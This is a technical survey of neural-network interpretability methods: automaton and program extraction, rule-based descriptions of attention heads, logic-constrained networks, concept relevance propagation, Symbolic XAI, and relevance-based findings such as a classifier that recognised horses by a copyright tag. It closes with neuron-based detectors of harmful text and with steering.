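A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, a table that gives the next state for each state and input symbol, and a label of "accept" or "reject" for each state. Two states are enough to track whether the running maximum of a sequence has exceeded 3. The automaton stays in the first state until a number above 3 arrives, then moves to the second and stays there. Tracking the maximum itself takes ten states if the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 9, and no finite number of states is enough if the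 inputs can be any real numbers.

*Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) uses the network as the teacher for L*, a learning algorithm from 1987. L* relies on membership queries, which check whether the network accepts a given sequence, and equivalence queries, which check whether a proposed automaton matches the network and, if it doesn't, return a sequence on which they differ.

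1. Collect some beginnings and endings of sequences, and ask about every combination.
2. Assign two beginnings to the same state if no ending tried so far leads to different answers.
3. Propose the smallest automaton that fits the answers.
4. If the teacher returns a counterexample, take a new ending from it and go back to step 1.

This takes time polynomial in the number of states. *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples* (2024), which extends the approach to transformers, notes that finding the smallest automaton that fits a fixed list of examples is NP-hard.

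Running the network answers a membership query, but an equivalence query generally can't be answered exactly. Weiss and colleagues therefore build a second, rough automaton by dividing the network's possible states into regions and following one sample state from each. When this automaton and the one from L* disagree about a sequence, Weiss and colleagues run the network on it. If the automaton from L* was wrong, the sequence is a counterexample. If the rough automaton was wrong, they split one of its regions. This check ensures that every counterexample is real, but agreement between the two automata does not prove that either matches the network.

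The method recovered the correct automaton for each of seven standard test languages in under two seconds. It also found errors in a network that had learned to recognize simple email addresses and made no mistakes on 40,000 training examples or 2,000 test examples. Within seconds, Weiss and colleagues found that the network accepted "5x.nem", which has no @ sign and no valid ending. Random sampling found no such errors in 400 seconds.

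Weiss and colleagues never obtained a good automaton for that network. After about three minutes, L* produced an automaton with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training examples was close to chance. They suspect that no small automaton could represent what the network had learned.

### From a trained network to Python

A few lines of code can describe an automaton with many states, because a program can calculate the next state instead of looking it up. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presents MIPS, which turns small recurrent networks into Python code.

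1. Train networks of different sizes and keep the smallest that solves the task perfectly.
2. Rewrite its weights in a simpler form that leaves its outputs unchanged, and round those that are almost whole numbers.
3. Group the states that occur in practice into clusters, and label each cluster with whole numbers or bits.
4. Find the shortest formulas that give the next state and the output, and put them into a Python loop.

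In step 3, a network with a single state number might produce the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 1.5·k + 0.2 for k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. The program can store the integer k instead of the original value.

For adding two binary numbers, MIPS recovered the method taught in school, with one variable for the current digit and one for the carry. Michaud and colleagues then used a verification tool to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. As with extracted rules, the proof applies only to the program, not to the network it was extracted from.

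The simplification in step 2 can determine whether the result is readable. For example, a program that adds the last five numbers in a list was full of confusing constants such as 480 and −187 without the simplification, but with it the program stores five numbers and adds them up.

MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 Turbo did not solve. GPT-4 Turbo solved 30, working from examples of inputs and outputs instead of a network. This comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. The two methods also explain different things, because a program written from examples describes the task rather than a particular network.

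The benchmark included only tasks that the networks had learned perfectly, so the 30 failures occurred during extraction. In some cases the states were too noisy to form a clean grid. In others the network used a continuous quantity, for example to determine which number occurs most often. MIPS also failed on the task of finding the largest number so far, which is the function that the small network computes when it receives its own output.

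### Rules inside an attention head

Transformers have no single state that they update step by step. They rely on attention heads instead, and earlier work on circuits usually treated the pattern of attention as given. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, derive rules for this pattern in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. They describe a head's inputs and outputs with sparse autoencoder features. The activation of an output feature u at position t is then

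u(t) = max(0, Σ_i a_ti · Σ_k f_k(i)·V(k))

and the attention a_ti that position t pays to position i is proportional to

exp(Σ_q Σ_k f_q(t)·f_k(i)·S(q, k))

Here f_k(i) is the activation of input feature k at position i. The value score V(k) measures how strongly feature k promotes u, and the attention score S(q, k) measures how strongly a position with feature q attends to one with feature k. Both scores come from the weights alone. Combining them gives three kinds of rule.

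- **Skip-gram rules:** if k occurs somewhere earlier and q occurs now, u becomes active. One feature in the first layer follows the rule "If … then".
- **Absence rules:** a third feature attracts the attention that k would have received, and so suppresses u.
- **Counting rules:** u depends on how often a feature occurs, or on which of two features occurs more often.

With 24,576 input features, there are about 604 million possible pairs of k and q. Friedman and colleagues take the 100 features with the highest value scores and the 100 best partners for each, which leaves 10,000 pairs. They rank the pairs by either the product of the two scores or a gradient that estimates each pair's effect on a small set of texts. Ranking by gradient captured more of the feature's activations with fewer rules, but also produced more false positives.

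To test the rules, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of every head and ran the model on 50,000 text sequences of 64 tokens. They drew 100 random features per head and, for each feature, collected the 100 passages that activated it most and 100 random passages that did not activate it (the paper's appendix gives 150 of each). They then used the rules to predict whether the feature was active. About 100 skip-gram rules joined by "or" were enough to describe most features well.

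Many of the rules in a list of 100 are similar. For example, a feature related to cars has rules that pair "vehicle", "vehicles" or "truck" with words such as "sober", "cruise" and "seat".

The rules worked less well in later layers, where each feature also needed more of them. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the sparse autoencoder features may be part of the reason. Later layers also seem to need longer rules, which involve more than two features. In the first layer, a rule reads as a pair of words because each input corresponds to a single token. Rules in later layers are harder to read because they pair features that themselves need explaining.

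### Why top examples hide absence rules

One feature in the first layer is active at the end of web addresses, following the rule ":// … com". Its activation drops if the word "twitter" appears. The value score of "twitter" is only −0.007, so the word barely lowers the activation directly. But its attention score is 0.097, compared with 0.079 for "://", and a head's attention weights always add up to 1, so attention to "twitter" leaves less for "://".

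Suppose "://" has a score of 2 before the softmax and a value of 1, while each distracting word has a score of 3 and a value of 0. With "://" alone, the output is 1. One distracting word lowers it to e²/(e² + e³) = 0.27, and two lower it to 0.16.

People usually interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Texts with a suppressing word activate it weakly, so they are left out, and readers are unlikely to notice. They would see only web addresses and conclude that the feature detects web addresses. Similarly, the inputs that activate hidden unit h1 most in the small network all have a high x1, and they don't show that x2 switches it off. Cammarata's team avoided this mistake in image networks by also examining what suppresses a unit.

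The paper gives different figures for how common such rules are. The abstract puts them at more than a quarter of first-layer features, the introduction at more than a third of skip-gram features, and the results section at a majority of skip-gram features. The last figure seems to cover all layers, and the share rises in later ones. All three are rough estimates, because Friedman and colleagues checked only the highest-scoring pair for each feature. A distractor may also matter little in practice, since only 5 to 25 percent of the examples that matched a skip-gram rule contained one. But when the researchers added a distracting word in front of matching texts, the average activation fell, and it fell further with each added copy of the word.

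Their main test is poor at detecting this problem. Its positive examples are the strongest activations, and a random passage rarely contains both ":// … com" and "twitter". A skip-gram rule that ignores the exception therefore scores almost as well as one that includes it, so the good scores probably overstate how complete the rules are. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives more weight to finding activations than to avoiding false alarms.

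They found only a few counting rules. One feature in the first layer becomes more active as the word "games" is repeated. A head can count this way if it divides its attention between that word and the start of the text. If the scores are equal, one occurrence receives half the attention, two together receive two thirds, and three receive three quarters.

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, replace an attention head's pattern with a Python program. They show a language model examples of where the head attends, have it write a program that predicts this from the text, and let it revise the program once. For each head, they pick the best program from those written for all heads. In GPT-2 small, the best program for 95.8 percent of heads was one written for another head. The overlap between predicted and real attention averaged 69 percent for GPT-2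 small, 74 percent for TinyLlama and 79 percent for Llama-3B.

Unlike a verbal description, a program can run inside the model. Replacing the best-matched quarter of attention heads with programs raised perplexity by as little as 16 percent on average. But in TinyLlama, switching those heads off did no more damage than replacing them, probably because many of them mostly attend to the first token and contribute little. In GPT-2 small and Llama-3B, the programs did better than switching heads off at every level tested. A program determines only where a head attends, and the network's own weights still determine what the head copies from there.

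### Networks that are formulas by construction

Łukasiewicz logic allows degrees of truth between 0 and 1, and defines its operations by simple arithmetic:

not x = 1 − x
x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)
x or y = min(1, x + y)

A neuron can compute the operations of Łukasiewicz logic exactly if its weights are −1, 0 or 1, its bias is a suitable whole number, and its activation function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. With two inputs of weight 1, a bias of −1 gives "and" and a bias of 0 gives "or". In *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, Leandro (2026) trains networks of such neurons and reads a formula from them layer by layer.

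The two-unit version of the small network, max(0, x1 − x2) + max(0, x2), is already such a formula, "(x1 and not x2) or x2", for inputs between 0 and 1. With x1 = 0.8 and x2 = 0.3, "(x1 and not x2)" is 0.5 and the result is 0.8, the larger input. The three-unit version cannot be read this way because its output weights are 0.5.

Training normally produces fractional weights, so Leandro has to force them to be whole numbers. One method rounds the weights whenever the network runs but updates unrounded copies. It succeeded in every trial on six small standard datasets and had the best overall accuracy. Another converged in a few steps on simple logical problems but did not always end at whole numbers. A third often ignored most inputs when many mattered. On MONK-3, an artificial problem, training produced the formula "not (body shape or jacket colour)", which classified 97.2 percent of cases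 correctly. The formula matches the network exactly, so both misclassify the same cases.

Skip connections allow deeper networks. Leandro proves that the neuron merging a skip connection with its block computes "and" or "or" if the neuron's bias is −1 or 0, whatever happens inside the block. But neurons inside the block may not match any logical operation, even with whole-number weights. The method then substitutes the closest formula, so the description is no longer exact.

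*Weights to Code* (2026) applies the same idea to a transformer. In its "Discrete Transformer", attention selects single positions and each small MLP has only a few inputs, so PySR can find exact expressions such as 2·u1 + u2. Substituting each expression into the next gives a formula in terms of the input tokens. Some designs reduce accuracy. Reading rules from the curved activation functions of Gamal El-Din and colleagues lowered it by 1.5 percentage points. A greater limitation is that these methods need a specially trained network, and the Łukasiewicz networks have been tried only on small tables of data.

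### Must a large model have a short description?

Most functions have no short description in any language. There are 2^1024 yes-or-no functions of ten binary inputs but fewer than 2^1000 descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million can have a description that short, even though listing all the answers takes only 1,024 bits. Trained networks, however, are not random functions. They learn from highly structured data and often give correct answers for inputs they have never seen.

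This ability to generalize is the best argument that short descriptions exist. We would not expect a network that has memorized its examples to be right about longer inputs, while a short algorithm works at any length. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea on small transformers trained on tasks such as copying a sequence or matching brackets. RASP is a programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The researchers can translate a transformer exactly into a RASP program if each normalization layer behaves like a linear function. But the program has a variable for every path through the layers, so its size grows exponentially with depth. They therefore remove every part that hardly affects the answers and replace learned tables with named operations, such as "attend to the previous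 position". They require the shortened program to match the model's output on at least 90 percent of inputs.

For models that also handled inputs longer than those in training, this method often produced short, readable programs, including one that keeps count of open brackets. It produced no adequate program for models that failed on longer inputs, and Huang and colleagues conclude that these models rely on more entangled mechanisms. However, a failed search does not prove that no short program exists, and the method is at a disadvantage on these models because their normalization layers are less likely to be close to linear.

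The email network is evidence for the opposing view. It passed every ordinary test, yet no one could find a small automaton for it. The transformers trained on planets show that accurate predictions of a system with a simple law do not guarantee that the network contains the law. Tan and colleagues argue that without a suitable design, a network may spread one function over many components, each holding only a fragment. The graph networks with 100 numbers per message fit this account.

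The evidence on model size is mixed. Hayes and colleagues found that programs matched attention better in larger models, and suggest that heads become more specialized when there are more of them. But their largest model had only three billion parameters, and a close match matters less for heads that contribute little. A network may have short local descriptions even if it has no short global one. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to networks' outputs near single inputs, which predicted nearby outputs better than linear approximations on eight datasets. A complete account of a network might still need a different formula for each neighbourhood of inputs.

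Large language models also store facts. No formula can derive the birthplaces of a million people from a few principles, so a program that reproduced such a model's answers would need a table of birthplaces. A short description of everything the model does is therefore very unlikely. The procedures that look up and combine these facts may still be simple, like the programs extracted for copying and counting brackets. But nobody has yet extracted a complete program of this kind from a large language model.

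## What is gained by combining the three kinds of method?

A heatmap over a photograph of a bird may mark the head without showing whether the network responded to the colour of the eye or to its shape. A prototype can show that a unit detects black eyes, but not whether that unit influenced the answer for this photograph. A rule such as "woodpecker if black eyes and dotted feathers" would give both the features and their role in the answer, but someone must first find units that detect those features. Several approaches therefore use the results of one kind of method as input to another. This makes the explanations more informative, but an error at one step can carry over to the next.

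### Relevance through a chosen unit

Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, start with ordinary layer-wise relevance propagation. At a chosen layer, their method, CRP, sets the relevance of every unit to zero except the units of interest, and then continues down to the pixels:

R_{i←j} = (z_ij / z_j) · δ_j · R_j

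Here z_ij is the contribution of unit i to unit j, z_j is the sum of these contributions, and δ_j is 1 for the selected units and 0 for the rest. The same kind of filter separated h1's share of the relevance from h3's in the small network. The relevance that remains after filtering measures how much the selected units mattered to this output, and the filtered heatmap shows where in the input their patterns appear.

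People usually show what the pattern is with the images that activate the unit most. Achtibat and colleagues instead pick the images in which the unit had the most relevance for a given class. In the small network both choices give the same order, because a hidden unit's relevance is always half its activation. With another layer, the orders can differ. If a new unit computes max(0, h3 − 2·h1), the inputs (6, 0) and (3, 3) both give h3 an activation of 6. But at (6, 0), h1 reduces the new unit's output to 0, so h3 has no relevance, while at (3, 3) the output is 6 and h3's relevance is also 6.

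Choosing example images by relevance instead of activation changed the interpretation of VGG-16's response to a photograph of a safe with a watermark. The images that most activated the filters behind the watermark's relevance suggested that the filters detected white strokes, while the images in which the filters were most relevant showed written characters. One of these filters also contributed to "whistle", "mop" and "can opener", whose photographs often had similar watermarks. For "puma" it picked up whiskers, and for "spiderweb" the web. Relevance-based examples thus show how the network uses a unit to predict a particular class, and a name taken from one class may be wrong for another.

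Relevance can also separate units that seem, from their prototypes alone, to encode the same concept. Achtibat and colleagues found four filters that all responded to buttons and keys. In explanations of the class "remote control", the two filters for round buttons had positive relevance and the filter for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed.

CRP inherits the faults of the propagation rules used below the chosen layer. If those rules mix relevance as α1β0 does, two units that respond in the same area may get almost the same heatmap. CRP also uses these heatmaps to crop the example images, so a misplaced heatmap can crop out the detail that would have identified the unit.

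### Do people understand the combined explanation?

Achtibat and colleagues trained two image classifiers, one of which learned to use a thick black border around the picture. They showed explanations to people recruited online, 25 for each explanation method, and asked whether the border had influenced the prediction.

| Explanation | Influence correctly detected | Influence correctly ruled out |
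|---|---|---|
| CRP with relevant examples | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM, a coarser kind of heatmap | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50 percent in both columns. Participants who saw CRP explanations were also significantly more accurate than those who saw plain LRP or SHAP, but they rated the explanations the least clear of all. Those who saw integrated gradients did worst and were the most confident, so neither confidence nor perceived clarity indicated how well participants understood.

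The participants knew which flaw to look for, which is much easier than discovering an unknown one. No group saw example images without filtered heatmaps, so we can't tell from the experiment which half of the combination helped. Even with CRP, participants blamed the border in more than a quarter of the cases where it had played no part.

### Names for thousands of units

Inspecting examples by hand takes too long for a whole network. Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, automate the inspection with CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures to turn images and texts into comparable vectors. For each unit, they take about 30 example images, crop them with CRP and average their CLIP vectors. A user can then type "watermark" and find the units whose vectors are closest to the word's vector. To name a unit,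 the program picks the closest label from a list, or leaves the unit unnamed if no label fits better than an empty text. CRP then measures how relevant each named unit is to a prediction.

SemanticLens returns to choosing examples by activation, so it loses part of what CRP gained. It names a unit after what activates it, but its relevance scores measure what the network uses, and these may be different features. For instance, the paper gives the same ResNet-50 unit number to "long fur" and "Indian person", both found while explaining the class "ox". This may be a misprint, or the unit may respond to both.

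A medical example also shows that identifying what a unit represents may not be enough to control a network's behaviour. In a network that detects melanoma, Dreyer and colleagues found units for red skin, plasters and rulers, none of which should affect a diagnosis. They removed 40 of the 512 units in the second-last layer, but the network remained highly sensitive to all three. A reddish tint still lowered its accuracy on harmless lesions by more than 20 percent. The sensitivity fell strongly only when they retrained the network with such artefacts pasted onto random images. The units' names may still have been right, because other units can carry the same information.

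Some names are simply wrong. Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, describe a unit for spider webs that earlier methods named "spider", because most photographs of webs include one. Their remedy pairs each example with a very similar image that hardly activates the unit, and subtracts what the two share:

v = p − γ·⟨p, n⟩·n

Here p and n are the unit CLIP vectors of the example and its partner, ⟨p, n⟩ is their similarity, and γ sets the strength of the subtraction. In a simplified space where "carton" is (1, 0) and "cat" is (0, 1), a photograph of a cat in a carton might be (0.6, 0.8), so the closest name is "cat". If the partner shows only a cat, its vector is (0, 1), and full subtraction with γ = 1 leaves (0.6, 0), so the closest name becomes "carton".

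To test the names, Bouanani and colleagues generated images from each one and measured how strongly the images activated the unit. Across 200 units of a ResNet-50, images generated from SemanticLens's names reached an average of 28 percent of the highest activation in the dataset, and images from the new names reached 34 percent. The average rose to 41 percent when a vision-language model that had seen both sets of images proposed extra names.

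Subtraction can also remove too much. One unit for elephants, whose partner images showed other animals from the same habitat, was named "elephant tree", a plant. Halving γ changed the name to "African elephant". In skin photographs, the examples and their partners had an average similarity of 0.96, and at that similarity full subtraction shrinks a vector of length 1 to 0.28. The resulting names fitted the units worse than SemanticLens's when the only candidates were the dataset's eight diagnoses, but better when a language model had proposed extra candidates. With the extra candidates, halving γ improved the fit further.

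*LINE* (2026) tests a unit's name more directly, by using an image generator to remove the named object from a photograph. For example, removing a barometer lowered the activation of a unit named after it. But the generator sometimes leaves the object in place or adds flaws to the image, so a test may fail because of the edit rather than the name.

Named units can serve as the conditions of a rule. Lee and colleagues describe methods that combine concepts found in a network's activations with logical statements, such as "a train that is long and carries freight is a long freight train". They warn that a classifier trained separately to detect a concept may respond to something that is only correlated with it. A rule based on such a classifier could be valid for the data without describing anything the network uses.

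### The relevance of a logical formula

Symbolic XAI, which Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Symbolic XAI*, introduced, avoids naming hidden units by building formulas from parts of the input, such as words. It first splits the output into one term for every set of parts:

μ_L = Σ_S (−1)^(|L| − |S|) · f(x_S)

The sum runs over all subsets S of the set L. |L| and |S| are the numbers of parts in each, and f(x_S) is the output when only the parts in S are present. Each term measures what a set contributes beyond what its smaller subsets contribute.

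At (3, 2), with absent inputs set to zero, the small network outputs 3 for x1 alone, 2 for x2 alone and 3 for both. The terms for the single inputs are therefore 3 and 2, and the term for the pair is 3 − 3 − 2 = −2. The three terms add up to the output of 3. The negative term shows that the inputs are partly redundant, because the larger one alone gives the same output as both.

The relevance of a formula is the sum of the terms for the sets that satisfy it.

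| Formula | Terms included | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 3 and −2 | 1 |
| x2 | 2 and −2 | 0 |
| x1 and x2 | −2 | −2 |
| x1 and not x2 | 3 | 3 |
| not x1 | 2 | 2 |

The relevance of "x1" is the fall in output when x1 is removed, and the relevance of "not x1" is the output that remains. Dividing each term equally among its inputs instead gives 3 − 1 = 2 for x1 and 2 − 1 = 1 for x2, which are their Shapley values. So x1 gets 1, 2 or 3 depending on whether all, half or none of the redundancy is subtracted from it, a choice that is visible in the terms but not in a heatmap.

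The terms also reflect logical structure. For a network that outputs 1 for yes and 0 for no, "either input is enough" gives 1 for each input and −1 for the pair, while "both are necessary" gives 0 for each input and 1 for the pair. But like Shapley values, the terms depend on the value that replaces an absent input. In the small network, a replacement value of 1 shrinks the pair term to −1, and a value of 2 reduces it to zero. An unsuitable replacement value can therefore create or hide a logical relation. Each formula also describes only one set of input values, whereas the extracted rule "IF x1 > 3 OR x2 > 3" makes predictions for others too.

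For transformers and graph networks, Schnake and colleagues can also obtain the terms from relevance propagation. They follow relevance along every path that visits one token per layer, and add up the relevance of the paths that visit exactly the tokens in a given set. This avoids unnatural inputs with missing parts, but errors in the propagation rules affect every formula.

### Words, faces and molecules

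When a language model classified the sentence "That was not bad" as positive, LRP assigned high relevance to both "not" and "bad". Symbolic XAI assigned high relevance to the two words together and little to either without the other, so the model had treated them as a phrase.

Schnake and colleagues then searched for the formulas that best matched the terms in 36 film-review sentences of the form "A but B". Of the best formulas, 83.9 percent required words from B to be present and 93.5 percent required words from A to be absent. This suggested that the model bases its verdict on the second half. They then tested the model on 410 such sentences, and its accuracy was 84.63 percent with the whole sentence and 84.39 percent with B alone. This test is convincing because it ran the model on new inputs, although similar accuracy does not prove that the model gave the same verdict on each sentence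 as on its second half.

In a test that removed words from film reviews, the model's score fell faster when the words were chosen with Symbolic XAI's formulas than with LRP. The average score during removal was −5.42 for Symbolic XAI and −4.78 for LRP. Part of this advantage arose because Symbolic XAI chose each word based on those already removed, while LRP ranked all the words once at the start.

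For faces, the parts were the eyes, the mouth and everything else. In a vision transformer that recognizes expressions, the mouth without the eyes mattered most for one happy face, and the eyes without the mouth mattered most for one sad face. The relevance of "not mouth" also correlated with the network's output after an editing program had painted over the mouth, so it gave some indication of how the network would handle masks. However, a separate program had outlined the parts, and the formula would still have contained the word "mouth" if that program had included some of the cheeks in the mouth.

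The molecular test used malondialdehyde, in which a hydrogen atom moves from one oxygen atom to another. Chemists expect the energy to depend mainly on the pairs of hydrogen and oxygen atoms. In a network that predicts the energy, the relevance of "oxygen and hydrogen" closely followed a standard formula for the energy between two atoms as the reaction proceeded, while the relevance of the oxygen atoms alone did not. The method suits this problem because the parts have undisputed names and chemists already divide energies into terms for single atoms, pairs and triples.

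### How the cost grows

An input with n parts has 2^n − 1 terms, which is about a million for 20 words and about 10^15 for 50. Schnake and colleagues therefore compute only the terms for sets of at most four parts when searching for formulas, which leaves 251,175 terms for 50 words.

Because of the limit, the search can miss the kind of rule the user is looking for. If a network outputs yes only when five conditions all hold, every term for one to four conditions is zero and only the term for all five is nonzero, so the search would find nothing.

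Checking a formula that the user already has in mind can take much less computation. The relevance of "x1 and x2" can be calculated from only four outputs, however many other parts there are: those with everything present, without x1, without x2 and without both. In the small network this gives 3 − 2 − 3 + 0 = −2, as before.

### From decisive units to words

TEXTER, the 2025 method of Yamauchi and colleagues that generated images for six units at once, goes on to translate those images into words.

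1. Use integrated gradients to score each unit's contribution to the predicted class, and keep the top six.
2. Generate an image that excites all six.
3. Convert the classifier's features for this image into a CLIP vector, using a linear formula fitted on ordinary photographs.
4. Compare the vector with a list of phrases and return the three closest.

The list contains 100 phrases that a language model wrote for the class and 30 that a vision-language model wrote for the photograph. For one picture of a cat, TEXTER returned "whisker spots", while an older method that translated the features of the whole photograph returned "cushions".

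Any of these steps can go wrong. The second step failed for an ordinary vision transformer until a sparse autoencoder provided better units. The third step applies a formula fitted on photographs to a generated image, although networks can process the two kinds of image very differently. If each of the four steps were right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the final words would be right only about 66% of the time.

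The main evaluation would miss many such errors, because it compares the phrases with TEXTER's own generated images. Even on that measure, TEXTER's phrases scored only slightly higher than phrases drawn at random from the same list, with similarities of 0.238 and 0.231 for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so most of their plausibility comes from the list. The older method did better when the phrases were compared with the original photographs. Yamauchi and colleagues reply that this comparison rewards describing whatever is visible. That is a fair point, but the generated images are still not an independent standard.

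In a third, more informative test, a program located the area of the photograph that each phrase described, and the researchers measured how the class score changed as they removed or restored that area. TEXTER's phrases did better than random phrases and the older method's phrases on all five networks, though sometimes only slightly.

Yamauchi and colleagues advise users to distrust an explanation if the classifier assigns the generated image and the photograph to different classes. This check can catch a failure in the first two steps but not in the last two. If a network recognizes safes by a watermark and "watermark" is not on the list, TEXTER will still return three phrases about something else. SemanticLens can leave a unit unnamed when nothing on its list fits. In the ox example, Dreyer and colleagues inspected such units by hand and found that they responded to palm trees, watermarks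 and Indian people.

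## What have the methods found that was later confirmed by other means?

An explanation is much more useful when it leads to a claim that someone can check independently, for example by changing the input, switching off some units or looking in the training data. The best-known case, from 2019, concerns photographs of horses.

### A copyright tag in the corner

Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP to examine a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes small patches of an image statistically. LRP had been extended to cover this design. The classifier was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard collection of photographs in 20 classes, and recognized horses about as well as a deep network did. But on some of the horse photographs, the heatmap hardly marked the horse. Most of the relevance lay in the lower left corner, on the small copyright tag of a website for horse pictures. About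 a fifth of the horse photographs in the collection had this tag.

The researchers then tested the tag itself. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, and when they pasted it onto a photograph of a sports car, the answer changed from "car" to "horse". This test doesn't depend on any propagation rule, so it would convince even someone who distrusts heatmaps. Ordinary testing had missed the fault because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs and had the same tags.

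Checking thousands of heatmaps by hand for faults like this is impractical, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy).

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group similar heatmaps together.
4. Look at a few photographs from each group.

Step 3 uses spectral clustering. The method computes the eigenvalues of D − W, where W is the table of similarities between heatmaps and D is a diagonal table of W's row sums. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of groups that have no similarity to one another. For example, suppose four heatmaps form two pairs, with a similarity of 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. Real groups always overlap a little, so in practice one counts the small eigenvalues that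 come before a jump.

For "horse", the analysis found four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and its rider, and in another on hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding. In the remaining two, it relied on the copyright tag, with upright pictures in one group and wide pictures in the other. This split shows a limitation of the method, which compares heatmaps position by position. It easily finds a tag that is always in the same corner, but would probably scatter the tag over many groups if its position varied. A person must also recognize that a group is suspicious, which is easier with a copyright tag than with a slight colour cast.

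### Shifting relevance towards the picture

Multimodal language models, which take pictures or sound as well as text, sometimes describe things that are not there. Allouche and Keshet (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time*, used relevance to change what these models do. They computed relevance with AttnLRP and found that the text tokens received most of it. The share for the picture or sound tended to be lowest, and most thinly spread, when the model was wrong. This suggests that the model invents things because it relies too little on the picture, though the low share could also be a side effect of whatever causes the error.

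Their method, LIME (no relation to an older explanation method of that name), tests this by intervening. Before each new token, it adds small corrections to the keys and values in every attention layer, and adjusts them to minimize

L_rel + λ·L_KL

L_KL measures how far the corrections move the model's predictions from the original ones. L_rel is low when the picture's tokens have a large share of the relevance:

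L_rel = −(average over picture tokens of log p_i)

where p_i is the softmax of the relevance scores. With one picture token of relevance 1 and one text token of relevance 3, the picture's share is 0.12 and L_rel is 2.13. If both have a relevance of 2, the share is 0.5 and L_rel falls to 0.69. The method discards the corrections after each token, and the model's weights never change. Nobody tells it which part of the picture matters, yet the relevance gathers on the part that the question is about.

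Errors fell in two tests. On POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in a picture, the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small model from 2023, rose from 79.8 to 87.9 percent, with the largest gain on the hardest version of the questions. In the second test, the model wrote captions, and the share that mentioned at least one nonexistent object fell from 52 to 42.7 percent. The captions also covered fewer of the real objects in the picture (72 percent, down from 75.2), so part of the improvement may come from saying less. That can't be the whole explanation, because two Qwen models made fewer of these errors while covering more of the real objects, though the change for the older one was small, from 46 to 44.5 percent.

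These results support the claim that relying more on the picture makes a model invent less, but they are weaker evidence that relevance is the right measure of that reliance. Two methods that do not compute relevance, MemVR and V-ITI, reached about 87 percent on the POPE questions, within a point of LIME. On the captions, MemVR cut the share with invented objects to 46.6 percent while raising coverage to 80.8, which some users would prefer. LIME also needs a lot of compute, because it differentiates through the relevance calculation several times for every token it writes.

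### Neurons for one language

Researchers can also use relevance to find neurons that a model may need for a particular task, then check them by ablation. In *CRANE*, Le and Li (2026) looked for neurons that Llama 2 7B needs for English, Chinese or Vietnamese. Earlier work had picked neurons that were active more often in one language. Le and Li instead computed each neuron's relevance over many texts and measured the kurtosis of the scores, which is high when a few values are extreme. They selected neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others, set their outputs to zero and gave the model a multiple-choice test in each language.

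| Neurons switched off | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| Set for Vietnamese | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Random set of the same size | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |
| Set for Chinese | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random set of the same size | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

The Vietnamese set matters, because a random set of the same size did little damage. Accuracy also fell most in Vietnamese. It is less clear that these neurons are specific to Vietnamese. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. Without the set, the model lost its whole advantage over guessing in Vietnamese, but also about two thirds of it in Chinese and half in English. Similarly, without the English set, accuracy fell 11 points in English and 9 in Vietnamese. Le and Li describe the neurons as selective but not exclusive, which is fair for these two sets, but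 their claim that other languages are largely preserved is too strong.

Switching off the Chinese set lowered the Chinese score by 1.6 points, less than switching off the random set did, and hurt Vietnamese more than Chinese. Ablation therefore confirmed one of the three sets fairly well, another partly and the Chinese set not at all.

The comparison with the activation-based method is the most useful result. Switching off the neurons that method selected changed the score in the intended language by about a point at most, and the Vietnamese score went up. A neuron that is active whenever the model processes Vietnamese may contribute nothing to the answer. The model is old and weak in two of the three languages, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

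### Choosing neurons by the text that excites them

The passages that most strongly activate a neuron in a language model serve as prototypes taken from real data. In the second part of their November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap asked whether such passages are good enough for practical safety work. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose neurons using their top passages, automated descriptions and the J-lens, which translates a neuron's output into words. Neither method needed labelled examples or further training, whereas probes need labels and sparse autoencoders need a dictionary trained in advance.

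The neurons were tested as detectors of harmful text. For example, a neuron described as responding to instructions for making weapons should activate on such text. The neurons generally did better than keyword search or a search for similar texts, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A trained classifier is therefore usually the better choice when good labels already exist. The neurons are more useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

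The neurons were also used for steering, which means adding a neuron's output vector to the residual stream and checking whether the model's behaviour changes as the neuron's description suggests. These vectors worked about as well as vectors obtained by training. Steering is stronger evidence for the descriptions than detection is. A neuron could detect harmful text by reacting to something that merely accompanies it, but if adding its vector produces the expected behaviour, the description must be right about at least part of what the neuron does. Both results are possible even if a neuron has several functions.

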